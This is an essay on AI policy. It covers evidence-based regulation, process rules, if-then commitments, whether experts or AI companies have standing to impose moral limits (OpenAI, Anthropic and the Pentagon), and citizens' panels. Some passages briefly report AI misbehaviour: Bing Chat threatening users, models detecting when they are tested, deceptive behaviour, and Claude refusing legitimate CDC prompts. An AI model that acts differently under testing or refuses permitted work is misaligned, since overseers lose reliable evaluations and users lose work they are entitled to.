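In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policymakers need evidence. But they argue that the available evidence reflects what people chose to study and publish, so requiring a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever hasn't been studied or published.

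Companies often keep the most useful information to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sent some users threatening messages. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions behind it. Vendors of emotion-inferring software similarly know how often it misreads people, so a regulator who waits for evidence may depend on them to disclose it.

Some effects are also harder to measure than others. A developer can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits in ways that simple tests miss. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, which made it easier for engineers to dismiss warnings. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have their own interests and blind spots. They cite an analysis in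 which 100 influential machine-learning papers mentioned performance far more often than users' rights, and another study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some time worked for or taken money from big technology companies.

They argue that industries have historically used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They follow the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who found this strategy in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, industry promoted slanted science and told the public that it was too soon to act. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

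Casper and colleagues find similar language in the AI debate. They also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had commercial affiliations not disclosed there. This is a fair complaint and a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

The historical cases support early action less than they seem to. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that existed. That case shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, not that governments should act without it. Ozone is a better precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. But they had a chemical theory that others could test, and no comparable theory predicts moral opinion. Delay also turned out to be a mistake in all four cases, whereas a fair sample would include technologies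 whose early condemnation faded.

### Rules that generate evidence

In the more original part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing information.

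They propose fifteen such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and would protect whistleblowers. Developers of the most advanced systems would register them and describe their basic features and intended uses. They would assess the risks themselves, pay independent assessors to do the same, and explain how they plan to reduce those risks. They would also document their security, their computing power and any procedure for shutting a system down, monitor their systems' effects after release, and report serious incidents. Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see an edited version. Courts could compare a company's practices with those of its competitors. The last measure is to label AI-generated content.

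The measures rely heavily on documents because companies have a reason not to write down their worries. Lawyers routinely advise engineers to be careful about what they put in emails, because those emails can help the other side win in court. A legal duty to document risks removes the advantage of staying silent. As of February 2025, by the authors' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures, while Britain and Canada had only their AI institutes.

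Opponents could say that the paperwork is a burden and that disclosure requirements will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to disclose much of this information. They add that if the information later persuades a legislature to go further, the legislature will be acting on evidence, as opponents wanted. This answer is convincing for large developers but less convincing for small companies that have made no such promises. Cato's worry about rules that protect large firms applies to those companies.

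The two camps have since moved closer together. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about a later paper, Rishi Bommasani said policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. California has also moved in this direction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The state later passed SB 53, which requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents.

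### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI improves faster than anyone can study its effects. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also said that waiting could make some risks impossible to reduce, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took the dilemma as its starting point. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned governments that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

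This closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that more time does not guarantee better evidence about AI. Collingridge expected knowledge to accumulate as a technology settled down, but AI keeps changing, so a careful study of one model may describe a product its developer has already replaced. Tests before release are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested.

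Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but it defers risks that would require capabilities it does not expect soon, because it expects to have warning before they arise. That might be reasonable for a developer with good tests, but the labour regulator has no test that would warn her of a change in moral opinion.

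### Deciding in advance what would count

In a conditional, or if-then, commitment, a company or government promises a specific response to a finding it names in advance. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is a language model's ability to provide expert help with weapons of mass destruction. Transformer, an AI news site, describes a possible response in which the company could release the model only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get such help from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A model without the ability would face neither requirement.

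Agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger a restriction should appeal to people who want to wait, since no restriction applies until that evidence arrives. It also helps people who fear delay, because the other side can't ask for a higher standard once the finding is in.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks were built on such commitments. Under Meta's, for example, the company would not release a model it rated high risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, which is closer to precaution than to waiting for evidence.

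It is unclear how well these promises work. Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies keep them, and the frameworks usually lack the numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that findings that could have triggered such a promise have already come in. If somebody in 2020 had promised to pause development if AI showed deceptive behaviour, the condition would since have been met or nearly met, and no pause followed. No promise was broken, because nobody had made one, but the example suggests that people get used to findings that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the commitment down early.

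The frameworks are also weighted towards dangers that are easy to test for. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, while unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent get less attention. Parliament could try to write a moral trigger for emotion-inferring software, such as a promise to ban it if two thirds of the staff who had worked under it for a year said anonymously that their employer had no right to use it. This would replace the regulator's forecast with a survey result that could contradict her. However, parliament would have to defend the figure of two thirds, and the staff may be expressing annoyance rather than moral conviction.

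### Wrongs that more data would not reveal

Suppose a call centre secretly runs software for a month that searches its workers' voices for fear and sadness. The managers delete the scores without looking at them. Nobody finds out, and nobody's pay, health or career changes. A researcher with access to every record would find no harm. Many people would still say that the employer wronged its workers. They may be mistaken, but a larger study could not show that they are.

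Better methods can uncover the subtle bias that Casper and colleagues describe, but with an affront to dignity, people still have to judge whether the treatment was acceptable after an investigation has established the facts. That judgment depends partly on facts such as whether the staff knew about the software and could refuse it.

Thierer's position leaves little room for such a judgment. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are, for example, highly probable, tangible, irreversible or catastrophic. Secret monitoring with no consequences is hard to fit into that list. He makes an exception for autonomous weapons because of their catastrophic consequences, but that reason would not cover Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity, which applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. He also suspects that some algorithmic police profiling is bad enough to restrict in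 advance. If he would object even to accurate profiling, he is relying on something besides harm. Because he wants courts to protect people's rights, he can accept a claim for invasion of privacy where the law already recognises one.

Cato cannot reject moral objections merely because they lack evidence of harm, since its own defence of free expression would fail the same test. It could reply that rights protect people mainly against the state, and that a worker who dislikes monitoring is free to leave. This is a consistent libertarian answer, but it is a moral theory that no amount of data about AI would confirm.

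The scientific version of this case can most easily accommodate concerns about dignity. Evidence about risks does not determine which risks a society should tolerate, so supporters of this version already have to draw on values from elsewhere. They could apply their high standard of evidence to the factual claims behind a moral objection and leave the objection itself to public debate. The EU's ban on using software to infer emotions at work could largely pass this test, because it rests on existing commitments to dignity and privacy and on the checkable claim that workers have little power to refuse.

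People who want to wait for evidence can therefore accept a moral objection without measurable harm when the public or the law already recognises it. They have much better grounds for resisting an objection that the public is only expected to hold later. A regulator who says people will condemn the software by 2036 is making a factual claim about future opinion, so it is fair to ask her for evidence, even if it is unfair to demand proof that the software makes anyone ill.

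Process rules could help to produce the evidence. Workers cannot form a view of monitoring software that they do not know is running. If employers had to announce the software, register it and show staff their own scores, people could judge it from experience while vendors continued to sell it. The workers monitored in the meantime would bear the risk, because a later ban would not undo any wrong done to them.

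## The objection that this is paternalism by technical elites

Suppose employers announce the software, staff see their own scores, and after a year or two surveys and complaints suggest that people who work under emotional monitoring come to detest it. The labour regulator now has decent grounds for her forecast, but a vendor can still ask who gave her the authority to decide what the public will eventually find intolerable. He may call her ban paternalism by a technical elite, meaning the developers, researchers and expert officials whose knowledge of a technology gives them unusual influence over its rules. Better evidence answers only part of this objection.

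### How the objection works

The regulator has to choose whose future judgment counts. Suppose that 70 per cent of monitored workers will condemn the software by 2036, but only 40 per cent of all adults will. Most of those adults will know the software only as customers. She can correctly forecast either condemnation or acceptance, depending on which group she picks. Picking a group is a moral decision about whose view should govern the workplace, and she cannot settle it by forecasting.

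Even if the regulator commits to a date by which her forecast should come true, nobody can check it when she uses it. An engineer who closes a bridge also predicts something that has not happened, but other engineers can repeat the calculation, and earlier collapses have tested the method. Outsiders have to take much more of the regulator's forecast on trust.

Forecasters can also benefit from their own predictions. A developer that never built emotion-inferring software loses nothing by predicting that people will condemn it, and gains if the prediction persuades parliament to ban a rival's product. The prediction may still be true, but outsiders are relying on the honesty of a developer that has a reason to exaggerate.

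Forecasters can also say "the public will agree" when they mean "we think so", and this affects how they treat people who disagree. Take a worker who likes the software because it stopped her supervisor from playing favourites. If the regulator says that monitoring is degrading, she can reply that it does not degrade her. If the regulator says that workers will come to find it degrading, her reply no longer counts as an argument, only as a sign that she has not come round yet. Ely had a similar complaint about judges who enforce the values they expect to prevail.

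### Being right and being in charge

A regulator who could see the future would escape most of these difficulties, but not the one that the philosopher David Estlund raises. His best-known statement of it is in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008). In a paper that makes the same argument, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority over everybody else. He asks anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls their mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

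*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of Estlund's view, sets out the argument he is attacking. The argument's premises are that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule. Its conclusion is that the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that an elite has special access to them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead rejects the premise that those who know the answers should rule.

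The regulator reasons the same way. She argues that she should decide because she knows what people will conclude by 2036 and they do not. Her opponents usually reply that nobody can know this. Estlund would grant that she knows it and still ask why she gets to decide.

Estlund argues that expertise justifies power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replied to the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy. Estlund said that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates decide better, and that this doubt is enough to defeat their claim to authority. AI researchers and senior officials tend to have similar educations and incomes, so a warehouse worker could reasonably doubt that they are good at predicting what warehouse workers will find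 degrading.

Caplan answered that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed, and explained in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question was a real one and that some bosses have a satisfactory answer to it. But Caplan thought "because I know best" was a better answer than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This criticism has some merit, since much depends on who counts as reasonable.

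The regulator, however, cannot use Caplan's reply. Because she based her case on what people will accept instead of arguing directly that the software is wrong, she can hardly ignore whether they accept her as the judge.

In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan praises the philosopher Jason Brennan's response to Estlund, which avoids the fallacy in another way. Brennan argues that badly informed or irrational people are not entitled to exercise power over others, without claiming that experts are entitled to rule. Most people know almost nothing about emotion-inferring software, so perhaps they should not decide about it. But the regulator's case depends on their becoming good judges of it later. If they can learn, she has a reason to inform them. Even if they could not, disqualifying the public would not give her the right to decide in its place.

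The regulator still has the powers that parliament gave her. Governments appoint experts partly because they know more, but the experts' authority comes from the appointment. She may therefore cap noise levels in a factory without asking anyone. Estlund's question is harder to answer when she uses a forecast of moral consensus to extend her powers from workplace hazards to dignity, and harder still for a developer, which nobody appointed.

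### Paternalism or unauthorised authority

The vendor objects to someone settling a moral question for others without the standing to do so. "Paternalism" is often the wrong word for this, since the ban may protect staff from their employers and is not meant to benefit the vendor himself.

The charge of paternalism and the charge that the regulator lacks authority need different answers. She can rebut the first by showing that the software wrongs third parties, but that doesn't show that parliament gave her the job of protecting them from that wrong. Conversely, a law that makes adults wear seat belts is paternalistic even though parliament has full authority to pass it.

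Defenders of early action nevertheless borrow heavily from the literature on paternalism, especially the idea that later consent can excuse an interference. Dworkin had applied this idea only to parents and children, but Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) extended it to adults. Her version faces the same objection as Chwang's, that an intervention such as brainwashing can produce the consent used to excuse it.

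Technical elites can shape opinion without coercion. Suppose a developer removes emotion inference from the assistant it sells to offices, and when workers ask the assistant why, it repeats the company's reasons. Five years later, 80 per cent of them approve of the removal. That figure includes workers who heard good reasons and were persuaded, workers who heard only one side, and many who have forgotten that the feature existed. The company could learn more by asking workers in a country where a rival still sells the feature. If they dislike it about as much, the removal probably did not create the disapproval.

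### When a company declines to sell

The objection applies to regulators and developers for different reasons. A regulator can penalise people who cannot switch to another regulator, but others in government can overrule her, and she earns nothing from the products she permits. A developer cannot penalise anyone, but it answers mainly to its owners and customers, and its income depends on what it decides to allow. Its lack of accountability is tolerable as long as it has little power over people who disagree with it.

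A company does not ordinarily rule anyone by declining to sell a particular use of its own product. A printer who turns down a political party's leaflets is acting on a moral view, but the party can go to another printer. Except in special cases, such as those covered by anti-discrimination laws, customers have no claim on any particular seller.

The answer to this objection depends on how easily customers can switch vendors. If ten similar vendors sell emotion-inferring software and one withdraws it, its customers lose perhaps a week switching to another. But if the vendor that withdraws it has 90% of the market, and its only competitor cannot take new orders for two years, most employers will have to do without the software until then, as they would under a temporary ban.

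A vendor that sells on conditions, unlike one that refuses to sell, would keep some influence over its customers after the sale. It might, for example, supply the software but forbid employers to use the scores in disciplinary hearings. How much influence it kept would depend on whether it could detect a breach and switch the software off.

### OpenAI and the "moral police"

In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would provide erotic content to adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He also wanted to help users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Altman applied the objection about technical elites to his own company and concluded that it should restrict adults less.

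In a longer extract in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post*, Altman compares the policy with age limits on R-rated films, a boundary society already draws, rather than appealing to anyone's future judgment. That August, he had said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar", explaining that such features would raise revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal. That explanation did not rely on a forecast of moral opinion either.

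One critic, the businessman Mark Cuban, did predict that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT, which is a warning about losing customers. He also said that nobody yet knew how addictive such systems could be, which is an argument for precaution. Neither is a prediction that people will come to think AI erotica is wrong.

Five months later the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to opposition from those three groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The company was waiting for evidence, but it did so before selling the feature.

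"Paternalism" fits this restriction better than most, at least where the company withholds erotica from adults to protect their own mental health. The fear that children will get past the age check is a different matter. Nobody elected Altman or the staff and investors who objected, and neither the adults who wanted the feature nor worried parents had a vote in either decision. But adults can find erotica in plenty of other places, so it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI was ruling them.

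### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a harder case because the customer was a government. Defence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company three days to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

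Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He did not appeal to future moral opinion, and he said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Better engineering would resolve his objection, but not one based on human dignity.

He came closer to a forecast on surveillance. He wrote that to the extent that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is only because "the law has not yet caught up" with the technology, which suggests that he expected the law to change. But his reason for refusing was that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, which Americans already hold, and he mentioned that members of both parties already opposed the government's purchase of personal data. Like the European legislators who banned emotion inference at work, he was applying an existing value to a new capability.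 The dispute is therefore much more about whether a developer has standing to act on a moral view than about the use of forecasts.

Hegseth challenged Anthropic's standing to set limits, accusing it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This applies Estlund's question about authority to a company. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that the Pentagon had no interest in either of the disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans (which he called illegal) and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could set the limits than about where they should be.

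Whether Anthropic had anything like a veto is partly a question of fact, which Judge Rita Lin examined in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The government gave itself six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that Anthropic's power over its customer was real but temporary.

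The best evidence for the government came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. He said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A company that grants or refuses exceptions during a military operation comes much closer to ruling than one that declines a contract. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

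Both sides accept that a company may refuse to sell. Amodei called the choice of contractor the department's prerogative. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, allows that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but he objects when a supplier that missions depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The two sides disagree about whether a company may sell on conditions. The Pentagon has a respectable argument here, because Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is supplementing the law with its own judgment. But buyers and sellers negotiate such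 terms all the time, and a buyer with other vendors can buy elsewhere.

Besides ending its own dealings with Anthropic, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

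That concern is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but it does not strictly contradict it, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

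On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

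Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic was right about surveillance or weapons. But the episode makes it hard to describe the company as governing the military, because the government could exclude it, cut it off from other customers and threaten to compel its services under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. An office worker whose employer uses the only available assistant cannot resist a developer's decision in these ways.

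### When the suppliers agree with one another

In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their argument was precautionary. They wanted to keep AI under human control and did not rely on predicting what the public will condemn. But their proposal is a greater exercise of authority than Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon could turn to other vendors when Anthropic refused, but if every leading laboratory accepted the same limit, a hospital that wanted a more capable system for drug research would have no vendor to turn to.

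The agreement would have to bind every laboratory, since a limit that one laboratory ignores protects nobody. That would make it resemble legislation, written by competitors with an interest in where the limit falls. A limit just above what the leaders can already build might do little except hold back everyone behind them. Altman himself raised the possibility in *Our principles* (2026) that a few would hold power in the future. The laboratories could meet much of this objection by asking legislatures to adopt, change or reject the agreement.

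Experts had already tried to agree on principles for AI in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those present. The last is that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". This presupposes a moral consensus among people in general, but the organisers measured agreement only among their guests.

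The organisers followed the model of a 1975 meeting of molecular biologists at Asilomar. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that they inherited its faults. At Asilomar, some 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, drew up safety conditions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the effort, thought it succeeded because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could handle. Scientists also valued it for sparing them strict government regulation.

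Critics see the same narrowness as a way of containing public controversy. By the time anyone else joined the discussion, the experts had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which left out questions about who should own the technology and what it was for. Blue and Hogan quote the complaint that the Asilomar story gives the public a role of "dependence", in which it learns from scientists what is at stake and when to react. The containment seems not to have lasted. During the controversy over genetically modified food in the 1990s, scientists' assurances about safety failed to satisfy people whose concerns were commercial and ethical. When some of the original organisers met again in 2000, with ethicists, lawyers and officials, they concluded that the old model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had become so strong in genetics.

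The AI principles compare badly with their model on this point. Berg and his colleagues were mostly publicly funded scientists, whereas many of the people at the 2017 meeting had a financial interest in AI. Berg later warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this sort of self-government. Blue and Hogan also point out that well-known critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended the meeting nor signed the principles.

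The critics' argument is weaker in places. They treat concern about superhuman AI largely as a diversion from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination, but a danger can be real even if the people who warn of it have money at stake. The principles were also voluntary. Their influence came from setting an agenda that later statements followed, which is a milder power than making rules, though the public finds it harder to notice and oppose.

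### What experts can say in reply

Experts who do nothing are also making a choice. If a developer sells emotion-inferring software without restrictions on the ground that it has no right to impose its morals, the decision passes to employers, who were not elected by their call-centre staff either. Altman's position has the same difficulty, because a company that writes the rules for a chatbot must either permit or forbid erotica, and both are moral decisions that affect many people. This reply to the charge of paternalism is stronger for workplace monitoring than for erotica, because permitting erotica lets adult users decide for themselves, while permitting monitoring lets employers decide for their staff.

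It would also be worse for experts to keep quiet about a danger that only they can see. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter that described the possible hazards of combining DNA and called for scientists to suspend the research until they understood it better. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology, and people outside the laboratories learned from it that there was something to worry about. Estlund's argument does not count against this, because scientists need no authority over others to publish what they know or to stop their own experiments. The same scientists were more open to the objection a year later, when they helped to write the conditions for everybody's research, although those conditions governed federal funding only after a public agency had adopted its own guidelines.

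The regulator can follow the example of 1974 without losing much legitimacy. She can publish her forecast and the evidence for it, name the groups whose judgment she chose to count, and leave the decision to parliament. A vendor who knows that the software often misreads people with certain accents can publish the error rates. The difficult cases are those in which the practice will become entrenched before anyone acts on the published information.

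For those cases, defenders of early action recommend reversible measures, which are supposed to leave the final decision with the public. But it matters who can reverse them. OpenAI announced its adult mode and shelved it within six months, but only the company could reverse that policy. By contrast, a parliament can repeal a regulator's temporary ban.

A developer can give the public something similar if it ties its refusal to a public decision. If Anthropic's objection to surveillance is that the law has not caught up, it could promise to refuse that use only until Congress has considered AI-driven surveillance and voted on it, and then to accept the result. It would have to accept even a vote it thought wrong, and a company that regards mass surveillance as incompatible with democracy may not be willing to. A developer of emotion-inferring software might find such a promise easier. It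 could hold back the feature for two years, pay for a citizens' panel that it does not control, and agree in advance to publish and follow the panel's recommendation.

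## The case for asking citizens first

A developer that agrees to follow a citizens' panel no longer has to rely on its own forecast. The labour regulator could likewise pick a few hundred people at random, help them understand emotion-inferring software, and ask what they think of it, instead of guessing what the public will conclude. Supporters think officials should generally seek a considered judgment from citizens now before acting on one they expect later. A fallible panel is still worth asking if its judgment is better evidence than the regulator's guess and easier to accept for a vendor or worker who disagrees with her.

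### How a panel works

Organisers of a citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, invite people at random and then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on. Members read balanced briefing papers, question experts who disagree with one another, and talk in small groups with a facilitator who stops the most confident from doing all the talking. They then vote on recommendations. The authority that set up the panel should have promised in advance to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly why not. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such exercises worldwide. In one of them, described in Pop Stefanija and Heyman's *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), Brussels residents discussed the use of an AI system to distribute electricity during shortages.

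A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, uses similar methods for a different purpose. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), it aims to find out what a representative sample of the public would think given time to consider an issue properly. Participants fill in a questionnaire before they learn anything and again at the end, and the organisers report how the answers changed. Participants don't have to agree on a recommendation.

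In 2017 South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to abandon them, but he let a sample of citizens consider the question first. After a three-day session, 59.5 per cent of the 471 participants wanted to finish the reactors, and his government resumed construction. Among participants who had a view, support for finishing them rose only from 57 to 59 per cent, but the share of undecided people fell from about 36 per cent to 3 per cent. This is encouraging for the regulator, since most workers in her country are undecided about the software.

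Simulating a panel would be cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate the Korean poll with AI agents built from participants' survey records. The agents did not reproduce the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Agents that debated did not consistently match the real panel better than agents that reasoned alone. This is a single experiment, but the regulator's task is harder because the regulator has no survey answers from the people of 2036.

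### Birch's division of labour

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes citizens' panels for decisions about beings that may or may not be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Science may be unable to settle whether they are. These beings include crabs, patients who do not respond after a brain injury, and possible future AI systems.

Birch starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, on purpose or through negligence, which he thinks all reasonable people accept. He then asks scientists to judge whether there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and whether they know enough to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. This is a more modest task than deciding whether the being is sentient. If it meets both conditions, it is a "sentience candidate", a category in which Birch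 puts octopuses, crabs and adult insects. If the evidence falls short but more research could plausibly change that, as with spiders, the being is an "investigation priority".

When scientists call something a candidate, they leave open what anyone should do about it. Birch thinks it reckless to put a candidate at risk without considering precautions, but he expects people to disagree about which precautions are proportionate. He would give that question to a panel of about 150 citizens. Officials would publish a shortlist of feasible options well beforehand, and outside groups could force them to add others. Over about six days, the members would hear from experts, discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25, and vote together. Elected representatives could then adopt, amend or reject the recommendations. The process would repeat periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerged.

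Birch divides the work this way to avoid what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". In March 2020, Britain's scientific advisers recommended closing schools so that hospitals would not run out of intensive-care beds. They could estimate the effect on infections, but their advice also implied that protecting vulnerable adults was worth the harm to children, and no democratic process had examined that judgment. Birch claims only that they had to use their own values to make a choice for the whole country, not that they were wrong. He doesn't think adding ethicists would solve this, because ethicists can explain a conflict between values but have no special authority to resolve it.

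Birch's own experience also persuaded him that panels can work. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions from members of the public who were discussing genome editing in farm animals. He had feared "expertise laundering", in which experts present their opinions and get them back as the will of the people. But the participants deferred to the experts on the science and disagreed with them about values. They worried, for example, that disease-resistant animals might help entrench intensive farming. An expert report soon afterwards treated intensive farming as already entrenched, and Birch thinks the public was better placed to judge that.

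The precautionary formula failed because a worker and her manager had no common scale for the harm of emotional monitoring, and a panel can help here too. Birch rejects measuring every policy in units of well-being for much the same reason, since choosing the unit already involves a value judgment. Panel members can hear from the worker and the manager, then vote on the options. The vote does not prove either side right, but both have more reason to accept it than to accept the regulator's private weighting.

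The boundary between the experts' work and the panel's is less clear than Birch would like. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on his book, objects that he does not sufficiently account for the values already present in science. His own definition supports the objection, because scientists who decide whether a possibility is "irresponsible to ignore" are making a moral judgment. If they set the threshold too high, no panel will consider the case. Parliament could reduce this problem by deciding how probable sentience must be before scientists have to refer a case to a panel.

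Birch allows people who lack the time or money for a panel, such as the head of a start-up, to ask what a panel would have decided. He calls this a "poor substitute" and does not accept inconvenience as an excuse for it. Acting on a forecast of moral consensus is much like guessing what a panel would decide, and the labour regulator has time to consult one.

### When decisive evidence may never arrive

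Possible AI consciousness is a difficult case for anyone who wants to wait for evidence. In a review of Birch's book, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we do not know what consciousness is, which entities have it, or how to test for it. AI adds what Birch calls the gaming problem: unlike a crab guarding a wound, a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about pain, so a convincing complaint may show only that the model is a good imitator. Birch would discount signs that a system or its designers could have learned to produce, and look instead for deeper computational features that are important in theories of consciousness, though the theories differ on which features those are.

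A forecast of public opinion would not settle the matter either. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) suggest that some people may come to think AI systems are conscious because they have grown attached to them, while others find the idea absurd. If the first group's view prevails by 2050, that will be little evidence of what the systems feel.

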